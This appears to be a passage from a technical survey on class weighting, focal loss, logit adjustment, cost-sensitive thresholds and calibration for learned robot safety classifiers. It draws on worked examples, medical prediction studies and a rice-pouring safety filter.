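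$$E_n = 1 + \frac{N-1}{N}E_{n-1} = \frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

"Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples" makes each class weight proportional to $1/E_n$ and scales the weights to sum to the number of classes. $E_n$, the effective number of samples, is the number of prototypes that a class's $n$ examples are expected to cover. If $\beta = 0$, every class has one prototype and the weights are equal. As $\beta$ approaches 1, every example counts as distinct and the weights approach inverse frequency. If $\beta = 0.99$, each class has 100 prototypes. In that case, 950 safe examples cover nearly all of their prototypes and 50 unsafe examples cover about 39.5 of theirs, so the unsafe class's weight is 2.53 times the safe class's.

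| Scheme, at 950 safe to 50 unsafe | Weight of a safe example | Weight of an unsafe example | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Class-mean loss | 1.05 | 20 | 19 |
| Inverse frequency | 0.53 | 10 | 19 |
| Class ratio on the unsafe class only | 1 | 19 | 19 |
| Square root of the class ratio | 1 | 4.36 | 4.36 |
| Effective number, $\beta = 0.99$ | 0.57 | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| Effective number, $\beta = 0.999$ | 0.15 | 1.85 | 12.6 |
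| Effective number, $\beta = 0.9999$ | 0.10 | 1.90 | 18.2 |

The effective number is only as accurate as the guess at $N$. Cui and colleagues had no practical way to find a separate $N$ for each class, so they used one value for the whole dataset. That assumption is doubtful for robot recordings. Fifty unsafe images could all come from a single spill, filmed at 15 frames a second for a little over three seconds, and contain only as much information as a few distinct examples. With $\beta = 0.999$, the formula would count them as about 49.

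The schemes with a ratio of 19 differ only by a constant factor, which doesn't change which parameters minimize the loss. But in plain gradient descent, doubling the loss has the same effect as doubling the step size. If the training objective has a second term, such as a penalty on large parameters, doubling the classification loss also halves that term's relative influence. A developer who switches between these schemes may have to retune the other settings.

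### What a weight does to the boundary

Suppose the true probability that a state is unsafe is $\eta$. With cross-entropy and a weight ratio of $r$, the expected loss at that state is proportional to

$$-\,r\,\eta\log p - (1-\eta)\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest when

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta} + \log r.$$

A class weight therefore adds $\log r$ to the log-odds of every state. When $r$ equals the class ratio, it cancels the shift that the imbalance caused. In the running example, where safe scores average 0 and unsafe scores average 2, the cutoff becomes $1 + \tfrac12\ln(19/r)$:

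| Weight ratio | Cutoff | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | 68.2% | 0.7% |
| 2.53 | 2.01 | 50.3% | 2.2% |
| 4.36 | 1.74 | 39.6% | 4.1% |
| 12.6 | 1.21 | 21.4% | 11.4% |
| 19 | 1.00 | 15.9% | 15.9% |

The full ratio makes the two error rates equal here, but that is best only if a given rate of misses is as harmful as the same rate of false alarms. The table describes a classifier that minimizes the expected loss, which a neural network that fits its training data perfectly may not do.

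After weighting, the classifier's output is no longer the probability of danger, so a developer who needs that probability has to subtract $\log r$ from the log-odds, as in King and Zeng's correction. Weighting also magnifies labelling mistakes in the rare class. If an annotator marks one safe image as unsafe, it takes 19 correctly labelled copies of that image to balance the error.

One experiment contradicts the table. Cha and colleagues trained a small neural network on 3,000 artificial examples with 20 features, at ratios of 4, 9 and 19 to one. Fixed class weights lowered the share of rare examples the network caught at every ratio, from 44 to 31 percent at 19 to one. The AUROC stayed at 0.79, so the network ranked examples about as well as before, and the decision boundary had apparently moved in the wrong direction. Nothing in the formula explains this drop, and the result is weak evidence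 against weighting unless someone reproduces it.

### Focal loss: weighting by difficulty

A class weight treats every safe example alike, whether the classifier finds it obvious or nearly gets it wrong. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, wanted a loss that ignored the obvious ones. Their detector checked about 100,000 locations in each image, of which only a few contained an object. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The focal loss is

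$$-\,\alpha_t\,(1-p_t)^{\gamma}\log p_t,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is an ordinary class weight, equal to $\alpha$ for the rare class and $1-\alpha$ for the common one. The factor $(1-p_t)^\gamma$ shrinks the loss on examples that the classifier already gets right. With $\gamma = 2$, an example at $p_t = 0.9$ counts 100 times less than under cross-entropy, while one that the classifier gets wrong counts at most four times less.

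Down-weighting easy examples matters most when the class ratio is extreme. If a classifier assigns a 1 percent chance of danger to each of 99,900 safe steps and only 10 percent to each of 100 unsafe steps, the safe steps contribute a total cross-entropy loss of 1,004 and the unsafe steps 230, so the easy examples dominate. Under focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ and equal class weights, the totals are 0.1 and 187.

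Lin and colleagues first tried class weights alone. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector ranks real objects above false detections.

| Loss | $\alpha$ | Weight ratio, rare to common | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.5 | 1 | 30.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.75 | 3 | 31.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.99 | 99 | 28.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.999 | 999 | 25.1 |
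| Focal, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.5 | 1 | 32.9 |
| Focal, $\gamma = 2$ | 0.25 | 1/3 | 34.0 |

In object detectors, where the class ratio can reach about 1,000 to one, a mild weight on the rare class helped slightly, but a weight near the full ratio did worse than no weight. Average precision doesn't depend on a single cutoff, so the heavy weight must have damaged the ranking as well as moved the boundary. The best focal loss gave the rare class less weight than the common one. Focal loss already discounts easy background locations, so the objects need less extra emphasis. A developer therefore has to choose the class weight $\alpha$ and the focusing parameter $\gamma$ together.

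Unlike a class weight, the focal loss does not correct the class ratio. With equal class weights, the ideal classifier under focal loss still classifies a state as unsafe when its true probability of danger exceeds one half, but the estimated probabilities move towards one half. Minimising the expected focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ turns a true probability of 5 percent into an estimate of about 25 percent. A safety filter with a fixed probability threshold would therefore need a new one after a switch to focal loss.

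Cui and colleagues point out that losses emphasizing hard examples also concentrate on wrongly labelled ones, because those look hard too. This is a serious concern for safety classifiers trained on datasets that copy an episode's label to each of its steps, since many safe steps are then marked unsafe.

Lin and colleagues also changed the model's initialization, without changing the loss. Training with ordinary cross-entropy diverged until they set the last layer's starting intercept so that every location began with a 1 percent probability of containing an object. For 950 safe and 50 unsafe examples, the equivalent intercept is $-\ln 19 = -2.94$, which gives every example a 5 percent starting probability of being unsafe. The safe examples then push the intercept down with a total force of $950 \times 0.05 = 47.5$, and the unsafe examples push it up with $50 \times 0.95 = 47.5$. This removes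 the early pull towards "safe" without moving the loss's minimum.

### Logit adjustment: a class offset

A class weight multiplies the loss, but a developer can also add an offset to the score inside the loss. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to do this. A logit is the score that a network produces for a class before converting scores to probabilities. With two classes, the difference between the logits is the log-odds of "unsafe", here called $s$.

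The first method is to train with ordinary cross-entropy and then subtract $\tau\log p_c$ from the logit of each class, where $p_c$ is the class's share of the training data and $\tau$ is a tuning constant. At 950 to 50 and $\tau = 1$, this adds 2.94 to $s$. King and Zeng used the same kind of correction for rare wars, but here it is used to make the classes count equally. Menon and colleagues make the same point, and add that $\tau$ often needs a value other than 1 because neural networks' probabilities tend to be inaccurate.

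The second way puts the offset into the training loss:

$$\log\!\Big(1 + \Big(\tfrac{n_S}{n_U}\Big)^{\tau} e^{-s}\Big)\ \text{ for an unsafe example}, \qquad \log\!\Big(1 + \Big(\tfrac{n_U}{n_S}\Big)^{\tau} e^{s}\Big)\ \text{ for a safe one}.$$

At $s = 0$, with $\tau = 1$, an unsafe example has a loss of $\ln 20 = 3.0$ and a safe one has a loss of 0.05. The classifier must therefore score unsafe examples well above zero to make their loss small, while scoring safe examples far below zero reduces their loss only slightly. When using the classifier, the developer leaves out the offset and labels an example unsafe if $s$ is positive.

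Weighting by the full ratio and logit adjustment have the same ideal boundary, which minimises the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate. Menon and colleagues prove that a family of losses shares this boundary. With two classes, for a loss to belong to this family, the weight ratio multiplied by the exponential of the offset must equal the class ratio. At 950 to 50, the class ratio is 19, so a weight ratio of 4.36 with an offset of $\ln 4.36 \approx 1.47$ would also work, because $4.36^2 \approx 19$.

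The losses differ in the size of the gradients they produce. For a badly misjudged unsafe example with $s = -3$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score has magnitude 18.1 with a class weight of 19, and 1.0 with logit adjustment. A few unsafe examples can therefore cause very large training steps under a class weight, whereas under logit adjustment no example's derivative can exceed the maximum possible under ordinary cross-entropy.

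Training with the offset and adding it after training give the same solution when the loss has a single minimum, as in logistic regression. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) finds the same equivalence in the gradient-descent setting it analyses. Menon and colleagues expect the two versions to differ in neural networks, where training can end in different local minima.

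The full offset may also be the wrong size on a finite dataset. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) took an image classifier trained on balanced data and averaged its predicted probabilities over an imbalanced training set. The averages were lower than the true class frequencies for common classes and higher for rare ones. The paper therefore multiplies the offset by an adjustable coefficient. Similarly, in the running example, the balanced cutoff of 1 labels about 193 of 1,000 examples unsafe, although only 50 are.

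Experiments on other data suggest that the choice of method affects precision more than it affects the number of rare examples caught. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compared six losses on biological data in nine settings. Compared with cross-entropy, Cui and colleagues' class-balanced loss raised precision on rare classes by 3.1 percentage points and the share of rare examples caught by 5.4 points. Logit adjustment caught a similar number of extra examples but had the lowest precision of the six losses. The paper concludes that logit adjustment mostly moved the threshold. The class-balanced loss must have done something more, since a lower threshold alone would normally reduce precision. These problems had many classes, so the results are only a rough guide to a classifier with two.

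Developers should avoid correcting for the same imbalance twice. Balanced sampling, which draws every class equally often, already corrects the imbalance that a class weight is meant to correct. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested this double correction on a set of 100 image classes, the largest of which had 100 times as many examples as the smallest.

| Correction | Accuracy, all classes | Common classes | Rare classes |
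|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sampling | 45.8% | 64.3% | 18.2% |
| Logit adjustment | 47.2% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Both | 45.0% | 48.7% | 31.4% |

Using both corrections improved performance on the rare classes but made it much worse on the common ones. In the running example, correcting twice would lower the cutoff to −0.47 and give 0.7 percent misses and 68 percent false alarms, the reverse of the uncorrected classifier's rates.

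### Hidden weights in published losses

Papers on safety classifiers often don't mention class weights, but every loss has them. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance* and *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* both use the class-mean hinge loss, which in terms of the danger score $s$ is

$$\frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{\text{safe}}\max(0,\ \delta + s_i) + \frac{1}{n_U}\sum_{\text{unsafe}}\max(0,\ \delta - s_i).$$

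In the second paper, the loss also adjusts the world model that compresses the images, so the class balance influences which details the compressed state keeps. The classifier for detecting spilled rice was instead trained with binary cross-entropy, and the filter's threshold was then set from 50 recorded spills.

Because training uses small batches, the class sizes in the formula can be counted within each batch or over the whole dataset. Counting within each batch is risky when unsafe examples are rare. At an unsafe share of 5 percent, about 4 percent of random batches of 64 contain no unsafe example, which leaves the unsafe average undefined. At a share of 0.1 percent, 94 percent of batches contain none. When a batch contains a single unsafe example, that example counts as much as all the safe ones together. Fixed weights from the whole dataset avoid the undefined average, although many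 batches will still have no unsafe examples to learn from.

Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, use almost the same hinge loss but add up the examples without dividing by the class sizes:

$$\sum_{\text{safe}}\max(0,\ \delta + s_i) + \sum_{\text{unsafe}}\max(0,\ \delta - s_i).$$

The summed hinge loss is the pooled loss multiplied by $n$. With 950 safe examples and 50 unsafe ones, the safe class has 19 times the total weight of the unsafe class, although the formula appears to treat them equally. Tabbara and colleagues trained classifiers in four simulated environments, including a humanoid robot placing an apple in a bowl and a car following another car. If the share of unsafe examples differed between environments, the relative weight of the classes did too. They also add a smoothness penalty, defined as an average.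 Because the hinge loss is a sum, its size relative to the penalty depends on the number of examples in each training step. The signs in the printed formula are also worth checking before reuse, because the formula pushes the scores of unsafe examples above zero, while the paper's text defines the failure region as scores at or below zero.

*Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) trains a function that should be at most zero on every starting state and positive on every unsafe state, and should also satisfy a condition on how it changes over time. Each requirement has its own coefficient in the loss, but the coefficient multiplies a sum over sampled points, so class sizes still matter. In the paper's example of a car following a straight path, the unsafe region has about 27 times the area of the starting region. With equal coefficients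 and the same grid spacing in both regions, the unsafe points would have about 27 times the total weight. This imbalance favours the unsafe class and is due to the geometry of the problem, since the points don't come from recorded behaviour.

The hidden weights matter less if the loss can reach zero. Zhao and colleagues train until it does, then formally verify the result. A function with zero loss satisfies every requirement at every sampled point, so it minimizes the loss for any positive weights. The weights determine the outcome when the classes overlap or the classifier is too simple to separate them, because reducing errors on one class can then increase errors on the other.

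### The largest violation and the smallest margin

In *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) train a network to set limits on the actions that an agent may take in each state, whereas the losses so far score a state with one number. The network chooses $g_i$ and $h_i$ from the current state, and an action $x$ is allowed if $c_i(x) = g_i \cdot x - h_i \le 0$ for every limit $i$. They fix the length of $g_i$ at 1, which makes $c_i(x)$ the signed distance from the action to the limit. Otherwise, the network could bring the loss to zero by setting every $g_i$ and $h_i$ to zero.

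A safe action should satisfy all the limits, so its loss is its largest violation. An unsafe action has to break only one limit, so its loss is the smallest margin by which it satisfies any of them:

$$\max_i\,\max(0,\ c_i(x))\ \text{ for a safe action}, \qquad \min_i\,\max(0,\ -c_i(x))\ \text{ for an unsafe one}.$$

Suppose the network allows actions between −1 and 1. A safe action of 1.3 exceeds the upper limit by 0.3, so its loss is 0.3. An unsafe action of 0.6 is 0.4 inside the nearer limit, so its loss is 0.4. Suppose also that 95 percent of the examples are copies of the safe action and 5 percent are copies of the unsafe one, all in the same state. The pooled loss is $0.95 \times 0.3 + 0.05 \times 0.4 = 0.305$, and the class-mean loss is $0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7$.

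Now move the upper limit and keep the lower one at −1:

| Upper limit | Loss on the safe action | Loss on the unsafe action | Pooled loss | Class-mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.665 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.305 | 0.7 |
| 1.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.035 | 0.7 |

Raising the limit to 1.3 cuts the pooled loss by almost 90 percent, although the unsafe action is still allowed and now lies further inside the limits. The class-mean loss doesn't change, because the mean loss on the unsafe class rises by as much as the mean loss on the safe class falls. It is the same for every limit between 0.6 and 1.3, and a slightly larger weight on the unsafe class would lower the limit to 0.6.

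Raising the lower limit to 0.6 would separate these two actions perfectly, but the network may be unable to do that. Pham and colleagues build it so that at least one action is always allowed, which prevents the limits from contradicting each other. If that action is 0, the lower limit can never exclude 0.6.

With more varied data, the best position for a single limit is where the weighted count of safe actions beyond it equals the weighted count of unsafe actions within it. This is because a small increase in the limit reduces the loss of each of those safe actions and increases the loss of each of those unsafe actions by the same amount, before weighting. The number of false alarms therefore equals the number of misses under the pooled loss, while the class-mean loss makes their rates equal. If the scores in the running example were actions with only an upper limit, the pooled loss would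 put the limit at 1.95, with about 24 misses among the 50 unsafe actions and 24 false alarms among the 950 safe ones. The class-mean loss would put it at 1, with both rates at 16 percent.

Pham and colleagues balance the two loss terms through the batches, without explicit weights. Their maze dataset had 7,228 safe and 15,994 unsafe examples. The safe examples came from 500 recordings of a person steering the agent with a mouse. The researchers generated the unsafe ones by testing which moves from the recorded positions would hit something, and by reversing the person's moves. Each batch contained 32 examples of each class, so training used each safe example about 2.2 times as often as each unsafe one. On average, this gives the class-mean loss up to a constant factor. The researchers also mention weighting the terms by class proportion as an alternative. Under the pooled loss, the unsafe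 majority would have tightened the limits. With a single limit, the false alarm rate would have settled at about 2.2 times the miss rate.

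## Which weight is right when misses cost more than false alarms?

The right class weight depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, how common unsafe states are in use, and how common they are in the training data. Weights that equalise the classes reflect only the last of these, so they set a trade-off between misses and false alarms that the developer may not have chosen. A developer can instead train without weights, then set the decision threshold according to how much worse a miss is. Most of the evidence favours this approach when the classifier's output has to serve as a probability.

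### The cost rule

Let $p$ be the probability that a state is unsafe, $c_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of a miss and $c_{\text{false}}$ the cost of a false alarm. Labelling the state safe has an expected cost of $p\,c_{\text{miss}}$, and labelling it unsafe has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{\text{false}}$. The unsafe label is therefore cheaper when

$$p > \frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{false}} + c_{\text{miss}}}.$$

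*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for the general case, where correct decisions can have costs too. If both errors cost the same, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.05, so the filter should step in even when a state is almost 95 percent likely to be fine. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so nobody has to estimate the absolute cost of an accident.

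The cost of an error is the difference in outcome between the wrong decision and the right one. Suppose that stopping a robot wastes one minute whether or not the danger was real, and that a spill takes 20 minutes to clean up. A false alarm then loses one minute, and a miss loses 19, because stopping would have taken one minute anyway. The threshold is therefore 1/(1 + 19) = 1/20. Comparing expected delays gives the same threshold, since stopping wastes less time on average when $20p$ exceeds 1.

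It is easy to assign these costs incorrectly. Elkan describes German loan records that came with a cost of 5 for lending to a bad customer, 1 for refusing a good one and 0 for refusing a bad one. The bank's cash flow is the same whenever it refuses, so both refusals should have the same cost. The mistake leaves the threshold at 1/6, because the cost differences between wrong and right decisions are still 5 and 1, but it distorts any comparison of total costs between groups with different shares of bad customers.

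Costs can also vary within a class. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the whole amount, while refusing an honest one costs about $20 in annoyance plus the lost 2 percent fee. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20. The rule then refuses a $100 payment when the probability of fraud is above 15 percent, and a $1,000 payment when it is above 4 percent. Similarly, a miss can do more harm when a robot is near a person than when it is in an empty room. A threshold that changes with the situation can account for this difference, which a single class weight cannot.

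### The price hidden in balanced weights

Because a weight ratio of $r$ adds $\log r$ to every state's log-odds, a weighted classifier with a threshold of one half labels a state unsafe when its true probability exceeds $1/(1+r)$. This matches the cost rule when

$$r = \frac{c_{\text{miss}}}{c_{\text{false}}},$$

provided that unsafe states are as common in use as in training. At 95 safe examples to 5 unsafe ones, inverse-frequency weights have a ratio of 19, so they treat a miss as 19 times as costly as a false alarm. Elkan proves the equivalent result for the number of examples: to keep the usual threshold of one half, multiply the number of safe examples by $c_{\text{false}}/c_{\text{miss}}$. With 950 safe and 50 unsafe examples and a cost ratio of 19, that leaves 50 of each.

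The running example, with normally distributed danger scores, shows what happens when 19 is the wrong weight. The cutoff is 2.47 without weights and 1 with balanced weights. The next table gives the total cost over 1,000 states, measured in false alarms.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Total cost without weights | Total cost with balanced weights | Best cutoff | Total cost at the best cutoff |
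|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 159 | 2.47 | 40 |
| 5 | 177 | 190 | 1.67 | 138 |
| 19 | 654 | 301 | 1.00 | 301 |
| 100 | 3,414 | 944 | 0.17 | 579 |

Balancing the classes is worse than doing nothing unless a miss is more than about 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as bad, balancing still gives misses too little weight.

Operators would mainly notice that precision falls from 71 to 22 percent with balanced weights. Without weights, the classifier raises 22 alarms, of which 16 are correct. With balanced weights, it raises 193, of which 42 are correct. That may be a good trade if the robot only slows down at each alarm, but it is a poor one if a person has to investigate each alarm and starts to ignore them.

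### The unsafe share in use

Let $\pi$ be the unsafe share in the training data and $\tau$ the unsafe share in use. The cost rule applies to probabilities in use, while training produces probabilities that fit the training data. Bayes' rule links the two, and the weight ratio that gives the cheapest decisions at a threshold of one half is

$$\frac{w_{\text{unsafe}}}{w_{\text{safe}}} = \frac{c_{\text{miss}}}{c_{\text{false}}}\times\frac{\tau/(1-\tau)}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

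Balanced weights set the left side to $(1-\pi)/\pi$. The training share then cancels, and the implied cost ratio is $(1-\tau)/\tau$. Balanced weights therefore imply a higher cost for each miss when unsafe states are rarer in use. If a robot's policy improves and the unsafe share falls from 5 percent to 0.1 percent, the implied cost of a miss rises from 19 false alarms to 999, although the accidents are no worse. In the running example, the balanced classifier still catches 84 percent of unsafe states, but only about one alarm in 190 is correct.

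An unweighted classifier has the same problem to a lesser degree. If 5 percent of its training data were unsafe and it runs where 0.1 percent of states are unsafe, a threshold of one half is right only if a miss is about 53 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is actually 19 times as bad, the formula gives a weight ratio of 0.36, so each unsafe example should get less weight than each safe one, even though unsafe examples are rarer.

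The unsafe share can also change within a single project. In Ayotunde and colleagues' forest recordings, it was 24 percent in the training set, 53 percent in the tuning set and 13 percent in the test set. If nothing else had changed, a window with a 0.5 probability of being unsafe in the training set would have had a probability of 0.78 in the tuning set and 0.32 in the test set. A developer who chose a threshold on the tuning set to suit known costs would have set it too low for the test set.

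These corrections also require the mix of states within each class to stay the same, but that mix could easily change as the robot improves. The robot may stop making crude mistakes first, which would leave fewer, subtler failures that were rare in the classifier's training data.

### Weights that undo biased sampling

The second factor in the formula is useful even when misses and false alarms are equally bad. If the developer labelled unsafe and safe examples at different rates, this factor restores their true proportions.

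Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, weighted labelled examples by the inverse of their group's sampling rate. Their detector learns what a language model's internal activations look like on safe text and flags whatever looks unusual. They adjusted its scores using a small labelled sample, which in one version contained half of the familiar safe inputs, 1 percent of the unsafe inputs and 1 percent of the harmless inputs from unfamiliar sources. The weights were therefore 2, 100 and 100, so each labelled unsafe input stood for 100 unsafe inputs.

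An unsafe example counts 50 times as much as a familiar safe one here, to correct for how the examples were sampled. If the pool held 200,000 familiar safe inputs and 20,000 unsafe ones, a ratio of ten to one, the sample would contain 100,000 and 200 of them, a ratio of 500 to one. A weight ratio of 50 restores the true ratio, while equalising the classes would take a weight ratio of 500. With the true proportions restored, a well-fitted output is still a probability, so the developer can apply the cost rule to it. If a miss costs five times as much as a false alarm, the developer can either keep the weight ratio of 50 and use a threshold of 1/6, or raise the weight ratio to 250 and use a threshold of one half.

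Sampling weights need a known sampling rate, and staged failures do not have one. The Skittles spills that Nakamura and colleagues recorded are not a fixed fraction of the spills that would happen in ordinary use. A developer with such data has to estimate the unsafe share from ordinary operation, and the estimate will be rough if failures are rare.

### Turning a weighted output back into a probability

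Class weights ideally multiply the odds of danger by $w_{\text{unsafe}}/w_{\text{safe}}$, so dividing the odds of a weighted output $q$ by the same number recovers the probability:

$$p = \frac{q\,w_{\text{safe}}}{q\,w_{\text{safe}} + (1-q)\,w_{\text{unsafe}}}.$$

With weights of 19 to 1, an output of 0.5 means a probability of 0.05, an output of 0.9 means 0.32, and an output of 0.99 means 0.84. If the unsafe share differs between training and use, the developer also multiplies the odds of $p$ by $\frac{\tau/(1-\tau)}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$.

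The formula assumes that the weights had exactly their theoretical effect. Medical research is a good place to test this, because doctors need the probability itself and many diseases are rare enough that researchers routinely balance their data.

### The case against balancing when probabilities matter

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, trained logistic regressions to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant. In their training set, 518 of 2,695 patients had a malignant tumour. They trained on the data as it was and on data balanced in three ways: discarding patients with benign tumours, copying patients with malignant ones, and creating artificial patients by interpolating between similar malignant cases, a method called SMOTE. They did not test class weights, but copying has nearly the same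 effect in logistic regression, since a patient who appears four times contributes four times to the loss.

Balancing did not improve the ranking, as the AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 for every version, but it made the probabilities much too high. The calibration intercept, which is the amount to add to the log-odds to make the predictions right on average, was close to zero without balancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it. The size of this error is about what the theory predicts, since the log of the class ratio in the training set is 1.44.

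The researchers' simulations show the same pattern. The last column is an upper limit on the median intercept for the balancing methods.

| Share of events | Log of the class ratio | Calibration intercept after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | 2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | 4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

Re-estimating the intercept on the original data removed the error in nearly every scenario. The exception was a model with 24 input variables that had only about 25 events and 25 non-events left after discarding.

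At the usual threshold of 0.5, the unbalanced tumour model caught 31 percent of malignant tumours and correctly cleared 96 percent of benign ones. Lowering its threshold to 0.192, which was the share of malignant tumours in the training data, had about the same effect as balancing. Both approaches caught 69 to 75 percent of malignant tumours and cleared 74 to 78 percent of benign ones.

The inflated probabilities would mislead a doctor who chose a threshold by weighing missed cancers against unnecessary referrals. By the correction formula, an output of 0.3 from a balanced model corresponds to a true risk of about 9 percent. A doctor who set the threshold at 0.3, willing to accept about two unnecessary referrals for each cancer found, would be accepting about ten among patients at that threshold. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that, at thresholds of 0.3 and above, using the balanced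 models was worse than treating nobody.

Later studies found similar problems in models other than logistic regression. *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models* (2025) found in simulations that balancing made machine-learning models overestimate risk, and that recalibration did not always correct this. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested the three balancing methods on ten medical datasets with 605,842 patients. Balancing lowered the typical AUROC by 0.002 to 0.01 and made the predicted probabilities less accurate.

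The correction formula does not work for every model in Andersen and colleagues' results. In their data on undiagnosed diabetes, 4 percent of people had the disease, so balancing should lower the calibration intercept by about 3.2. Copying the rare cases lowered it by 3.1 for one kind of boosted decision trees. For AutoGluon, a tool that selects and combines several models, the intercept fell by only 1.6, and the spread of the predictions changed too. Subtracting 3.2 from AutoGluon's log-odds would have turned an overestimate into an underestimate. A developer who wants probabilities from a weighted neural network should therefore check the corrected probabilities on held-out recordings with a realistic share of unsafe cases before relying on the formula.

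Training on the original data does not guarantee good probabilities either. The random forest that Andersen and colleagues trained to predict low blood sugar had a calibration intercept of −2.73 without balancing. It was also the one model whose AUROC clearly improved with balancing, from 0.88 to 0.91 when the researchers discarded common cases, but its precision-recall performance fell. The researchers balanced every dataset to a one-to-one ratio and suggest that a milder ratio might distort the probabilities less. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a study of deaths after heart surgery, cites other work in which resampling appeared to improve discrimination for some algorithms, although the models often overpredicted events.

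Many researchers would not have noticed the problem in their own results. According to the review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), none of the 71 empirical studies it collected reported a measure of calibration.

How much this matters for a safety filter depends on how the filter uses the output. If it weighs the probability of a spill against the drawbacks of stopping, an inflated probability can lead to the wrong decision. If it only compares a score with a threshold chosen on held-out recordings, a constant error in the log-odds does no harm, because the choice of threshold compensates for it.

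### Setting the threshold on recorded failures

Elkan recommends training on the data as given and applying the costs afterwards. This works directly if the probabilities are accurate. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, which treat input features as independent, tend to give probabilities that are too extreme but often rank examples correctly. He advises finding the threshold for these classifiers by experiment.

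The rice-pouring experiment in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* took this approach with a robot arm that tilted an opaque bottle, either full of rice or empty. More than five spilled grains counted as a failure. The researchers compared two world models. One received only camera images, which show a spill but not whether the bottle is full. The other also received data from a touch sensor on the gripper. For each planned movement, the world model predicted the next frames and the classifier estimated the probability of failure in each one. The arm went ahead if the highest estimate was below the threshold and stopped otherwise.

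To set the threshold, the researchers let the arm spill rice 50 times and recorded the highest estimate before each spill. The camera-only model's estimates were far too low, falling below 0.2 for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. The model with touch gave such a low estimate only once. The researchers wanted the filter to let through at most 12 percent of spills, so they chose the threshold by conformal prediction, which sets a limit from the ranks of held-out scores. Here, the limit is the sixth-lowest of the 50 recorded estimates. If new spills resemble the recorded ones, the next one has a 6/51, or 11.8 percent, chance of scoring below it.

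The team then tested each filter on 50 pours with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one:

| World model | Threshold | Spills with a full bottle | Harmless pours allowed with an empty bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 0.02 | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 0.24 | 14% | 60% |

Both filters came close to the target, and seven spills in 50 is consistent with a true rate of 12 percent. The camera-only filter blocked 82 percent of harmless work, while the filter with touch blocked 40 percent. The threshold controlled the miss rate, but only the extra information from the touch sensor reduced the false alarms. A class weight could not have supplied that information. In the ideal case, it would have added the same constant to the log-odds of every estimate, the calibrated threshold would have moved with them, and each filter would have allowed the same pours.

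The two thresholds also show why a developer cannot apply the cost rule to poorly calibrated outputs. Both filters had the same task and the same target, but under the rule, a threshold of 0.02 would mean that a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, and a threshold of 0.24 would mean that it is about three times as bad.

A target miss rate doesn't depend on how common spills are in use, so the developer doesn't need to estimate the unsafe share. But whether 12 percent is a sensible target still depends on how bad a spill is, how often the bottle is full and how much a blocked pour matters. The guarantee also assumes that future spills resemble the recorded ones, which came from a policy the researchers had trained to spill. Another policy might spill in ways that are harder for the classifier to predict.

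Guaranteeing a low miss rate requires many recorded spills. With $n$ spills, the lowest miss rate this method can guarantee without stopping every pour is $1/(n+1)$, or about 2 percent for 50 spills. A 1 percent guarantee needs 99 spills, and 0.1 percent needs 999. The classifier must not train on these spills, so a developer with few unsafe examples has to divide them between training and setting the threshold.

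### When some failures are harder to learn

A single cost ratio for the whole unsafe class treats all failures alike, although some are harder to recognise than others. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey, 2025) studies a similar problem in behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy demonstrated actions. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up a block from the left, middle or right of a table. The arm did better on each position when all three had 21 demonstrations than when that position had nine and the other two had 27 each. Giving each behaviour equal total weight improved the results on imbalanced data.

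Parekh and colleagues point out that using equal weights means assuming all behaviours are equally hard and need equal precision. Their counterexample is a robot that learns both to drop a ball into a large bin and to throw one at a moving target. With equal weights, the robot may learn the drop almost perfectly while nearly all the remaining loss comes from the throw. Further training might improve the throw but overfit the drop. Even equal losses would not mean equal success, because a small error makes the thrown ball miss its target, while the dropped ball still lands in the bin.

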